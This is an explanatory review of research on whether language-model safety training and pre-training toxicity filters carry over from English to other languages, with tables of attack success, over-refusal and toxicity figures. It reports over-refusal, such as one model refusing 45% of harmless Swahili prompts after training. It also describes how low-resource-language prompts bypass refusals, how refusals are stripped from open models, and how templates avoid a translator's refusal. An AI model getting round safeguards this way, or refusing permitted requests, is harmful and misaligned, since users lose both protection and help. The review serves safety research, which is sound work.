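The 17 languages were ones that the Perspective API supports, so they exclude most low-resource languages. Among the 17, mGPT improved least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The models are also old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

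### Training on several languages at once

In *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) trained and tested a model in the same six languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Their results show how well multilingual post-training worked in 2024, but not how well English training transfers to other languages.

Paid native speakers wrote about 900 harmful prompts per language and labelled each harm as global or local. A global harm is recognisable almost anywhere, while recognising a local one depends on knowing a culture or its history. The team collected a Filipino set but didn't use it in training. One local prompt from that set asks why the Badjao shouldn't be educated. Recognising the harm depends on knowing that the Badjao are an Indigenous group whom the Philippine education system has left out.

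The researchers had a language model rephrase some of these prompts to make more training data, and GPT-4 chose the better of two answers to each. They trained a version of Aya 23, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, on data that was about 15% safety examples. SFT on the preferred answers cut harmful outputs by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. Adding DPO didn't improve safety, but it improved general answers, which GPT-4 preferred to the original model's 71% of the time, compared with 67.4% after SFT alone. DPO without SFT gave worse results on both measures.

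On prompts written by native speakers, harmful outputs fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where local harms increased.

Across languages, DPO after SFT reduced global harms by 64.2% and local harms by 59.7%. Training on global examples alone reduced local harms almost as much (59.3%), so a model can become safer without training on every local form of abuse. Training on local examples alone reduced both kinds of harm the most, global harms by 77.8% and local harms by 71.1%. Aakanksha and colleagues call this result surprising and say it needs more research, so it would be premature to drop global examples.

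GPT-4, the judge, missed much of the harm that native speakers found in a sample of outputs. It rated 30.8% of the original model's answers as harmful, while native speakers rated 56.7% as harmful. After SFT and DPO, the figures were 14.4% and 30.5%. By the native speakers' ratings, training reduced harm by 46%, slightly less than the 53% reduction by GPT-4's ratings. But native speakers still rated nearly a third of the trained model's answers as harmful.

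### Is English enough for refusals?

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compares English-only with multilingual training. The researchers built RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful answer to reject. They started with public versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had modified to remove the tendency to refuse, so that Meta's safety training wouldn't hide the effect of their own. They then ran DPO on different mixtures of languages and tested each model on 1,400 harmful prompts per language.

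The table gives the average ASR over all 12 languages, in per cent.

| Languages in the DPO data | Training examples | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals stripped) | 0 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Meta's original assistant, for comparison | Not applicable | 10.3 | 3.0 |

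The researchers conclude that English-only training isn't enough to make models safe in other languages. The larger model's results support this. After English-only training, it still answered 19.8% of harmful prompts in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training in all 12 languages.

The smaller model's results don't support this, since English-only training gave a lower average ASR than training on all 12 languages. But after English-only training, the model often replied in the wrong language. Only 23% of its answers to Slovak prompts were in Slovak. Across the six lower-resource languages, it replied in the right language 47% of the time, compared with 70% after training on all 12. A refusal in English still prevents the harm, but the user may not be able to read it. The larger model almost always replied in the language of the prompt.

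The amount of data is another problem, because the full set was 12 times as large as the English one. The researchers would have to train the larger model on about 35,000 English prompts to find out whether it needed more languages or just more examples.

A series of single-language runs on the smaller model did keep the amount of training data constant. English did best, with an average ASR of 2.5%, compared with about 21% for Latvian. Training on English even worked better than training on Latvian when the prompts were in Latvian (6.2% against 8.1%). Both models replied to those prompts in Latvian about half the time, so switching to English doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the English examples revived refusals that Meta had trained into the model and the stripping had only suppressed. If so, English might do less for a model with no earlier safety training.

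RefusEU contains no harmless prompts, and the paper doesn't report over-refusal. The training appears to have made the smaller model worse at ordinary tasks. Another language model scored answers to short everyday tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, from 1 to 5 for whether they did what the prompt asked. In the lower-resource languages, the smaller model's average fell from 2.1 to 1.1 after English-only training, while Meta's original assistant scored 2.7. Some of the low ASR may therefore occur because the model no longer does much of what it is asked in those languages. Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

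### Why does English training transfer at all?

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation inside mGPT. Part of each layer consists of thousands of units, or neurons, that respond to patterns in the text. Leaving out some details, that part of the layer computes:

$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_j \sigma(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j$$

Here x is the model's internal representation of the text so far, and k_j is the pattern that neuron j responds to. The function σ turns the match between x and k_j into an activation. The neuron adds v_j to the result, which makes some tokens more likely.

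The researchers found that 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons of this kind promoted toxic words and were active after toxic prompts. Some promoted words with similar meanings in many languages at once, such as sexual terms in English, Russian and French. Turning down all 36 by hand reduced the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After DPO on English pairs, these neurons were less active in every language, so English training had weakened a mechanism that the other languages also used.

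The formula may also explain why some languages benefit less. A neuron responds to Hindi abuse only if the model represents Hindi and English abuse similarly. The researchers measured this similarity by how often they could use the model's representations to match a sentence to its English translation. Toxicity fell more in languages with better matches, with a correlation of 0.73. It fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, and mGPT was trained on less text in these languages than in the others.

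Refusing probably transfers across languages less easily than avoiding certain words, because the model has to detect harm in the meaning of a request and then write a refusal instead of an answer. A harmful request worded politely in Swahili, for example, might not activate any of the neurons that promote abusive text.

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind refusals in the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. For each language, they compared the neurons that mattered most for harmful prompts with those that mattered most for ordinary ones. Fewer than 0.3% of neurons were specific to safety and shared with English. Disabling these neurons made the models refuse less often in other languages, while disabling random neurons had little effect. Languages that shared fewer safety neurons with English had higher attack success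 rates.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that other languages depend on the English safety mechanism. Their experiment shows some dependence, but disabling all of a model's safety neurons did much more damage than disabling only the shared ones. A language with little training text might also have both fewer shared neurons and weaker refusals, without one causing the other. They examined a different part of the network from the one containing mGPT's toxic neurons, so their results can't show which kind of mechanism is shared more widely.

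Another account concerns how strongly a model prefers safe answers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, measured this as a gap in average log-probability per token:

$$G = \frac{1}{|y_s|}\log P(y_s \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_u|}\log P(y_u \mid x)$$

In this formula, x is a harmful prompt, y_s a safe answer, y_u an unsafe one, and the vertical bars give the length of each answer in tokens. They translated 100 English prompts with their answers and compared the gap with the ASR in each language. These are the results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

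| Language | Gap | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22 |
| Korean | 0.29 | 50 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55 |

A gap of 1.58 means that the typical token of the safe answer was nearly five times as likely as that of the unsafe one. In Swahili it was only 5% more likely, so a slight change of wording could make the model favour the unsafe answer. However, the gap describes the weakness more than it explains it. Poor machine translation may also have made the safe answers in Swahili and Bengali less likely than well-written ones would have been.

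Zhao and colleagues' method, MPO, trains the model to bring the gap in each language closer to the English one, with a second term that keeps its handling of English almost unchanged. They compared MPO with other methods using the same 700 training pairs in seven languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in several languages, the original model's ASR in Swahili was 37.8%. It was 39.4% after SFT, 37.1% after DPO and 10.8% after MPO. With so few examples, SFT and DPO helped in most other languages but not in Swahili.

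In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) later ran MultiJail on a published MPO version of the same Llama model and found no such benefit. The MPO version's average ASR outside English was 3.9%, compared with 3.3% for the original. Different scoring rules probably explain much of the conflict. Zhao and colleagues counted every answer except a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, even if it was irrelevant, while Neuwinger and colleagues counted only unsafe answers. MPO may therefore have replaced many irrelevant answers with meaningful refusals without preventing much harm.

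These results don't show that toxicity training always transfers better than refusal training. The smaller RefusEU model allows a direct comparison because the researchers also tested it on toxic prompts in the same 12 languages. English-only training lowered the ASR on these prompts from 18.1% to 1.0%, while training in all 12 languages lowered it to 2.2%. English-only training therefore worked well for both kinds of harm in the smaller model. It fell short on refusals in the larger model, for which the paper gives no toxicity results. The contrast across studies may also be partly due to the choice of languages, since the toxicity tests by Li and colleagues left out the low-resource languages where refusals tend to fail.

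### SFT and DPO in 44 languages

The largest of these training experiments uses MSafeTemp, a dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues released in October 2026. They replaced the words that made English prompts harmful with labelled blanks, so that a language model would translate the sentences without refusing. The model then filled the blanks in each language with harmful or harmless content, and sometimes with local names. For example, a question about getting into an ex-partner's email account becomes harmless if the account is the user's own. The two versions have nearly the same wording, so a model trained on both has to distinguish them by what the user wants.

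The researchers turned about 2,000 English prompts into training data in 44 languages. About 10% of the SFT mixture was refusals, about 16% was helpful answers to harmless prompts from the safety data, and the rest was general instructions. For DPO, they sampled several answers from the fine-tuned model and paired good ones with bad ones. For Apertus, this produced 58,272 pairs, 91% of which taught the model to prefer a helpful answer over an unnecessary refusal.

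The table shows results before training, after SFT, and after SFT and DPO. ASR and over-refusal are averages over up to 60 languages. Toxicity is the score on PolygloToxicityPrompts, a multilingual test of toxic continuation. Mathematics is the score on English GSM8K problems. Higher is better only for mathematics.

| Starting model | ASR (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Toxicity | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
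| Apertus 1.0 8B, base | – → 3.3 → 1.5 | – → 13.5 → 7.7 | 45.9 → 14.4 → 7.1 | 49.9 → 45.2 → 46.9 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B, assistant | 10.3 → 3.0 → 1.4 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 | 4.7 → 11.7 → 5.8 | 63.3 → 50.3 → 51.4 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B, assistant | 2.3 → 3.0 → 1.3 | 23.2 → 13.5 → 6.0 | 7.8 → 9.4 → 6.1 | 80.2 → 72.8 → 72.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B, assistant | 21.5 → 4.3 → 2.9 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 | 7.0 → 7.0 → 5.7 | 83.0 → 75.6 → 76.2 |
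| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 15.9 → 1.7 → 2.0 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 | 4.4 → 6.7 → 6.1 | 84.0 → 67.9 → 68.5 |

The table leaves out the base model's ASR and over-refusal because a base model often continues a request instead of answering it. On one English test, the judge could score fewer than half of its replies. Toxicity can still be measured for the base model, since that test involves continuing text. SFT cut toxicity by more than two-thirds, and DPO then halved what remained.

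SFT accounted for most of the drop in ASR for three of the four assistants. The final ASR was 1.5% when the researchers started from the Apertus base model and 1.4% when they started from the finished assistant. The Apertus project's own post-training therefore added almost nothing to the final resistance on this test, although it did leave the assistant better at mathematics.

Fine-tuning can make a model refuse more harmful requests while also making its continuations more toxic. Supervised fine-tuning cut the Apertus 1.0 assistant's attack success rate from 10.3% to 3.0% but raised its toxicity score from 4.7 to 11.7. The general instructions in the training mixture seem to have caused the increase. Training the base model on the safety data alone lowered its toxicity score to 3.2, compared with 14.4 after training on the full mixture.

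DPO reduced over-refusal in every model, as expected from its training pairs, but Olmo still ended with far more over-refusal than it started with. Testing only in English would not have shown this increase. Olmo refused 10.3% of harmless English prompts before training and 10.1% after, while its over-refusal in Swahili rose from 0.3% to 45.1%.

These figures may overstate how much over-refusal affects users. Safety experts who spoke the languages agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, and most of the extra refusals after SFT were partial or hedged answers. However, on OR-Bench, a separate English test, the base model's over-refusal rose from 15.0% after SFT to 23.7% after DPO. The researchers' judge labeled about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts harmful, so a good model should refuse some of them.

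All four assistants lost between 7 and 16 points in mathematics. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that the quality of the general instructions is to blame, and their other runs support this. The Apertus 1.5 base model dropped from 67.6 to 58.0 after SFT on the full mixture, but only to 66.8 after SFT on the safety data alone. But leaving out the general data lowered the Apertus 1.0 base model's score on a test of general knowledge from 60.1 to 52.6.

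### Languages missing from the safety data

The harmful test prompts covered 16 languages that were not in the safety data. The next table shows the average ASR on translated prompts, as a percentage, before training and after both SFT and DPO.

| Assistant | 43 trained languages | 16 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
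| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |

This is strong evidence that refusals transfer across languages. Some of these 16 languages are closely related to ones in the training set, as Bosnian is to Croatian, but Georgian and Basque are not, and the Apertus assistant's ASR still fell from 13.7% in both to 1.3% in Georgian and 1.7% in Basque. All 16 languages may, however, have been in the models' pre-training data.

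Results in some languages were worse than the averages. For the same assistant, the ASR fell only from 12.4% to 9.7% in Zulu and from 11.1% to 6.9% in Hausa. Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%, even though its safety data included Amharic. Perhaps the original model wrote Amharic too badly to give harmful answers, and the training improved its Amharic more than its refusals.

These results are consistent with the English-only failures of the larger RefusEU model. Learning to refuse in 44 languages may teach a model something more general than learning to refuse in one. Neuwinger and colleagues didn't train a version on only the English part of their data, so their experiment can't show how much the variety of languages contributed.

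### What about reinforcement learning?

These experiments tried to reduce harm with SFT, DPO or, in one case, MPO. None used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Neuwinger and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. RLHF could give different results across languages because its reward model has to score harm in every language. A reward model trained mostly on English comparisons might fail to detect harm in a Bengali answer and give it a high score. DPO avoids that risk during training because it works without a separate reward model, although someone still has to label the pairs correctly.

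Llama 2-Chat doesn't show whether RLHF reduces harm across languages, because Meta tested its safety only in English. Li and colleagues cite two older, conflicting results, neither of which concerns harmful outputs. RLHF with an English reward model improved summaries in other languages, but preference training on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages. The large multilingual reductions in harm reported here are therefore evidence for SFT and DPO, not for RLHF.

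## Do pre-training safety measures work in languages other than English?

Pre-training safety measures probably work in other languages when developers apply them to text in those languages, but there is little evidence. The best controlled experiment dates from 2022 and tested translation systems. Some developers of multilingual chat models have filtered or labelled their corpora, but they didn't train an otherwise identical model on the untreated text, so nobody can say how much the measures helped. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes no such comparison in its account of corpus filtering. None seems to have appeared since, although a company, or a team that publishes in Chinese or Japanese, may well have run one.

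### Filtering the data of translation systems

Translation systems sometimes add insults that aren't in the original. One turned "Hi! I'm a gangly child" into a Catalan sentence with a word meaning "bastard". Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) call this added toxicity in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*. They measured it by translating 472,991 English sentences about different kinds of people and searching the translations for words on each language's toxicity list. The lists came from *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project that built a translation system for about 200 languages.

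To find out whether cleaner training data would help, Costa-jussà and colleagues trained small systems from scratch to translate from English into eight languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately. Each system learned from sentence pairs, an English sentence with its translation. If s is the number of listed words in the English sentence and t the number in the translation, the filters worked as follows:

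- The mild filter removed pairs where s and t differed by more than 1.
- The balanced filter removed pairs where s and t differed at all.
- The strict filter removed every pair with a listed word on either side.

A pair with an English insult and a matching Spanish one passes the balanced filter but not the strict one. The table gives the number of toxic translations the word lists detected.

| Target language | No filter | Mild | Balanced | Strict |
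|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 1,167 | 1,373 | 129 | 14 |
| Catalan | 1,910 | 1,483 | 360 | 0 |
| Chinese (Simplified) | 101 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Chinese (Traditional) | 17 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| French | 7,168 | 6,071 | 966 | 1,182 |
| Kinyarwanda | 3,697 | 3,029 | 70 | 55 |
| Spanish | 2,320 | 1,171 | 247 | 0 |
| Western Persian | 700 | 844 | 80 | 53 |

The balanced filter cut the count by at least 81% in every language. The mild filter was much less reliable, and the count rose in three languages. The mild filter keeps pairs in which one side contains a single insult that the other lacks, so the system can still learn the mistake that the test measures.

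Filtering hardly changed translation quality, except in French, where the score rose from 46.4 without a filter to about 63 with any of the filters. The unfiltered French system probably came from a bad training run, which would make its toxicity count a poor baseline. But the French toxicity count still fell by 84% between the mild and balanced filters, which had about the same translation quality.

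The study used the same detector to choose what to remove and to score the result, as Longpre and colleagues did in their English filtering study. Native speakers checked the detector on translations from a larger system. They rejected fewer than 1% of its detections in Catalan, French, Spanish and Basque, but 35.8% in Western Persian and 59.2% in Simplified Chinese. When they looked for toxic words the detector had missed, they counted only other forms of words already on the lists, so this check couldn't reveal insults missing from the lists.

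A similar experiment in *No Language Left Behind* covered translation between English and Samoan, Southern Sotho, Twi, Umbundu and Venetian. After filtering, the number of added toxic words fell in five of the ten directions, stayed the same in four and rose in one, from 14 to 22 for English into Venetian. Most of these counts were tiny. The toxicity filter was part of a larger clean-up that removed between a third and three-fifths of the pairs for translation out of English, so the reductions may not be due to that filter alone.

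Preventing harmful output is much easier in translation than in open-ended generation. The source sentence determines what the system should write, so an insult that isn't in the source is an error, and developers can find such errors by comparing each source sentence with its translation. Ordinary web text has no source to compare against, and when a language model continues a forum quarrel, an insult may be the most accurate prediction. A translation system also never has to decide whether to help with a request.

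Each of these systems generated text in only one language, and the filter checked text in that language. The results therefore support filtering Basque text to make Basque output less toxic, but they can't show whether filtering English text would have helped.

### Multilingual models without a control

Google put control tokens in some of the pre-training data for PaLM 2, its 2023 model. The product page lists "built-in control over toxic generation" but doesn't name any language in which Google tested it. The page does mention many languages when it claims that PaLM 2 is better at classifying toxic text, but a model could be good at recognizing abuse in Hindi even if its control tokens had no effect on the Hindi it wrote.

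Teuken-7B, a European model, scored well on tests of toxic continuation in German, English, French, Italian and Spanish. Its developers first removed harmful pages with hand-written rules and a simple statistical language model. They still saw room for improvement, so they applied a trained filter for adult content to the last two trillion tokens. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) credits the low toxicity to this filtering combined with instruction tuning, but gives no comparison that separates their effects.

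### Apertus: 1,811 languages and nine toxicity classifiers

The Apertus developers had a good reason to act before post-training. Anyone can download the model and train away its refusals, so Hernández-Cano and colleagues didn't want to rely on refusals alone. They built toxicity classifiers for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese in four steps:

1. They collected texts that annotators had scored for violence and for bias about race, gender, religion or ability. Any score above zero made a text toxic. For Chinese they added comments labelled for sexual toxicity.
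2. They dropped some harmless texts so that half of each training set was toxic.
3. An existing multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, converted each text into a list of numbers representing its content. A small neural network for each language then learned to tell toxic from harmless texts using those numbers.
4. The classifiers scored the web documents in each language, and the developers removed the 5% with the highest scores.

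Apart from English, only the 20 languages with the most text were filtered for quality or toxicity, and only eight of those had a toxicity classifier. The other roughly 1,800 languages in the corpus had no toxicity classifier.

Even in English, the developers did not apply the toxicity filter to much of the text. They exempted FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, two collections of educational web pages, reasoning that selecting for educational content had already filtered them. FineWeb-Edu supplied the general English web text for the first 7 trillion tokens of the 8-billion-parameter model's training. The exemption may be reasonable, but Longpre and colleagues found that selecting for quality can make a model's continuations more toxic.

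### What the Apertus safety tests found

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the finished assistants on LinguaSafe, a safety benchmark in 12 languages that gives more weight to more severe harm. The scores below are averages across its five categories (crime, explicit content, fairness, misuse and privacy), and lower is better.

| Language | Had a toxicity classifier | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
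|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | No | 49.5 | 47.2 |
| Bengali | No | 51.7 | 46.6 |
| Chinese | Yes | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| Czech | No | 52.5 | 47.8 |
| English | Yes | 51.0 | 48.8 |
| Hungarian | No | 53.1 | 48.6 |
| Korean | No | 51.0 | 47.4 |
| Malay | No | 52.6 | 48.2 |
| Russian | No | 49.7 | 47.6 |
| Serbian | No | 53.1 | 46.7 |
| Thai | No | 51.1 | 48.9 |
| Vietnamese | No | 51.4 | 47.6 |

The languages with a classifier don't score consistently better or worse than the others. Chinese has the best score for the smaller model, but English has the second-worst for the larger one. For each model, all 12 languages score within four points of each other.

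The filter may still have had an effect. The test prompt shows the model five requests and asks which are unsafe, so the scores seem to depend at least partly on recognising harm. In English experiments, filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising it, so a filter could make Apertus less toxic and still worsen its LinguaSafe score. The scores also come from assistants that had already been through post-training.

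The other safety benchmarks in the Apertus report used English. Both assistants scored 0.2 on a test of toxic continuation, but the 11 other fully open assistants scored between 0.0 and 4.2, so the test hardly separates them. In Neuwinger and colleagues' multilingual toxicity test, the filtered base model was much more toxic than the finished assistant, so filtering alone was far from enough.

The developers also manually questioned the assistants in several languages. The assistants were fairly good at refusing to confirm false medical claims, but less reliable in lower-resource languages. This probably has little to do with the toxicity filter, since a false claim about a cure can be worded politely.

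To measure the filter's effect, the developers would have needed to train a second base model in the same way on the same corpus with the toxic 5% left in. A more careful comparison would remove a random 5% from the second model's corpus, so that both models had the same amount of text. The main training run for the 70-billion-parameter model used about 6 million GPU hours, which explains why nobody trained it twice, but the developers could have trained a much smaller pair of models.

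Comparing filtered and unfiltered languages within Apertus cannot replace a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered text. Czech and Chinese also differ in how much training text there was, how much of it was abusive and how well the benchmark was translated. Because all the languages share the same parameters, filtering the Chinese text might also have changed the model's behaviour in Czech.

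### Removing 5% doesn't remove the same amount of harm

A fixed percentage has one practical advantage. Each classifier only has to rank documents within its own language, so it doesn't matter if a score of 0.8 means something different in Polish and Portuguese. But the amount removed no longer depends on how much harmful text there is. If h is the harmful share of a language's documents, f the share removed and q the proportion of removed documents that really are harmful, then:

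$$\text{harmful share left} = \frac{h - fq}{1 - f}$$

Suppose a filter removes 5% of the documents in each language. In the first language, 2% of the documents are harmful, and 30% of those the filter removes are harmful, so the harmful share falls to about 0.5%. In the second, 12% of the documents are harmful. The classifier is much better there, and 80% of what it removes is harmful, but the harmful share is still 8.4% afterwards. Even a perfect classifier would leave 7.4%, because the filter has to stop at 5%. In the first language, a perfect classifier would remove all the harmful documents and then have to remove harmless ones to reach 5%.

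Toxicity detectors also work much better in some languages than in others. *No Language Left Behind* tested its word lists on English comments and machine translations of them. The lists caught 71.4% of the toxic comments in English and 63.6% in French, but only 22.8% on average across the languages that the system translated reasonably well. Translations that softened the abuse may explain some of the drop. Apertus used trained classifiers instead of word lists, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But its developers found a similar weakness in a commercial moderation tool, which missed a threat in Portuguese but gave the English translation a violence score about 0.9 higher.

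Results were also uneven in mC4, a multilingual web corpus filtered to remove pages containing "bad words". *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) later searched the filtered corpus for toxic text to build a benchmark. In nine languages, including Arabic, French and Korean, it found a toxicity rate below 0.01% in 5 million samples, but rates were higher in other languages. The differences could come from the word lists, the original web pages or the classifier that measured toxicity.

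The best amount of text to remove probably differs by language too. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compared keeping 56% of the text with keeping only the best 10% or 20% and repeating it. The stricter selection made results worse in Arabic, but not in the high-resource languages. That study filtered for quality, but a toxicity filter also removes text and may leave too little in a smaller language.

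### Would English measures help in other languages?

Any answer is an inference for now, because the relevant studies examined finished models or later stages of training. The controlled pre-training experiments also can't simply be repeated in new languages. SafeLM was trained on English, so testing it in Swahili would mostly measure its poor command of the language.

The main reason to expect English safety measures to work in other languages is that a multilingual model seems to use the same mechanisms across languages. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning one such mechanism, which means deleting parts of the network, reduced harmful answers in all three models and all ten languages tested, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. When the researchers only translated the requests, harmfulness was already low before pruning,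 so the reduction was small. If English filtering kept this mechanism from developing, other languages should benefit too. Research on safe behaviour also supports transfer. Zhang and colleagues found safety neurons shared with English, and *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) found partly shared pathways through the network.

However, sharing could spread harm from unfiltered languages. If a developer removes every English page about opening padlocks but leaves the Polish ones, the model may learn the method in Polish and explain it in English. *Deep Ignorance* used mostly English text, so it didn't test this. Dan and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on a small toxic dataset in one language weakened safety in others, which suggests that the risk is real. The risk is probably greater for dangerous knowledge than for abusive language, because a few pages may be enough to teach a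 fact.

English may also be a poor starting point for safety measures meant to work in other languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) broke models' internal activity into features and found that those for English were the least similar to those for other languages. In Llama and Qwen models, features linked to harmless text were more language-specific than features linked to harm. The paper interprets this as a sign that refusal is harder to transfer between languages than the detection of harm.

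If that also holds for pre-training, some methods should transfer between languages better than others. SafeLM's harmfulness tag relies on detecting harm, so a multilingual model trained with English tags might detect a harmful passage in Swahili. English refusal conversations might transfer less well, so the model could recognise a harmful request in Swahili and still answer it. But refusals can transfer to some extent, because those that Neuwinger and colleagues taught in 44 languages carried over to 16 others. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) casts more doubt on training in English alone, citing benchmarks on which it didn't transfer readily.

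English measures are least likely to help with harms that have no English equivalent, because a model can't learn from English pages to avoid an insult that never appears in them. The toxicity lists in *No Language Left Behind* mostly began as translations of an English list, and translators could add only about 40 local terms. The team acknowledges that some toxic expressions have no clear English counterpart.

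If developers can transfer the classifier to other languages, they may not have to rely on the model to carry safety across them. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) extends English classifiers to other languages using machine translation and multilingual embeddings, which are numerical representations like the ones Apertus used. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* presents evidence that several languages share some markers of quality.

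Toxicity filters may be harder to transfer between languages than quality filters, since toxicity depends more on local usage. Dan and colleagues warn that multilingual filters can mistake idioms, dialect and reclaimed slurs for abuse. Machine translation also supports a limited number of languages. *No Language Left Behind* covers 202, about a ninth of the number in the Apertus corpus.

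## When can reductions in two languages be compared?

Suppose training halves a model's attack success rate (ASR) in English but lowers it by only a third in Swahili. The difference could arise because the training worked less well in Swahili, because some requests changed meaning in translation, or because the judge missed more of the harm in Swahili. To compare the two reductions, a researcher needs equivalent requests, a judge that is equally accurate in both languages, answers that people can understand, similar starting rates, and a measure of over-refusal in each language. Few studies have all of these. Most evidence of the problem comes from finished assistants, but a comparison of filtered and unfiltered pre-training would have the same difficulties.

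### Do the requests mean the same thing?

Most multilingual safety tests translate English requests, and some of the translations are wrong. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, had native speakers rate the 945 Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations in MultiJail. The speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found notable problems in another 66, about 11% in total. One translation turned hot-wiring a car into warming it up. A model may well answer the milder question, and the answer can then count as a safety failure.

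Some of the English requests were also a poor test of safety. A language model rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card details. A model that refuses this request is scored as safe.

Even a perfect translation can change how a request comes across. The native speakers looked at 30 perfectly translated requests for which models' safety differed unusually from their safety in English. They saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a slur known only in the United States or wording that sounded less threatening in their language. With so few examples, such mismatches are only a plausible explanation for some of the differences.

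The templates in MSafeTemp, the dataset behind the 44-language training experiments, allow a closer comparison. Neuwinger and colleagues filled the blanks in each translated request with either general harmful content or references to local groups, institutions and events, then tested leading open assistants without further training. The table gives the results, as percentages, for requests in up to 60 languages, based on 200 English requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

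| Assistant | ASR, original English | ASR, translated | ASR, localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 1.0 8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Apertus 1.0 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
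| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 25.1 |

English results don't predict whether a model will be more or less safe in other languages. Olmo answered none of the 200 original English requests harmfully, but 13.7% of the translated ones. Chance can't explain this difference, because a true English rate much above 1.5% would probably have produced at least one harmful answer. Llama was less safe in English than in translation. Both patterns also appeared on a separate set based on 500 English requests, where the rate of harmful answers rose from 2.8% in English to 10.7% in translation for Olmo and fell from 6.7% to 5.6% for Llama.

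The comparison with English changes more than the language, though, because each original request appears once, while its translations come in several paraphrases with different harmful content. On the 500-request set, paraphrases broke every model more often than the main translation did, by up to 3.7 points. The paraphrases made no such difference on HarmBench, so they don't explain Olmo's result there. The content of the blanks also mattered on the 500-request set, where testing just one version of each template would have missed about half of the templates that could break a model in some version.

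The localised and translated columns also cover different requests, because local references fitted only about a quarter of the HarmBench templates. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared matching requests, localisation lowered the ASR for five of seven models. With the wording held fixed, the models failed about equally often on local and general content, but fewer than half of the failures were the same, so two tests with the same ASR can reveal different weaknesses.

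Safety experts checked labels in 11 of the languages and accepted 91% of the "harmful" labels and 65% of the "harmless" ones. Each language had only one or two raters, too few to tell whether the labels are better in some languages than in others.

### How a judge's mistakes change the result

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful answer, or it can flag a harmless one. The rate it reports is:

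$$O = sT + f(1-T)$$

T is the true share of harmful answers, and O is the share of all answers the judge flags. The sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful answers the judge flags, and f is the share of harmless answers it flags.

Suppose training lowers the true rate of harmful outputs from 20% to 10% in both English and Swahili. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.02 in English, compared with 0.6 and 0.05 in Swahili.

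| | Before training | After training | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate in both languages | 20.0% | 10.0% | 50% |
| Observed in English | 19.6% | 10.8% | 45% |
| Observed in Swahili | 16.0% | 10.5% | 34% |

The training worked equally well, but it seems to have worked better in English. Before training, Swahili also looked like the safer language.

Subtracting the "after" equation from the "before" equation shows what happens to a reduction measured in percentage points:

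$$O_{\text{before}} - O_{\text{after}} = (s-f)(T_{\text{before}} - T_{\text{after}})$$

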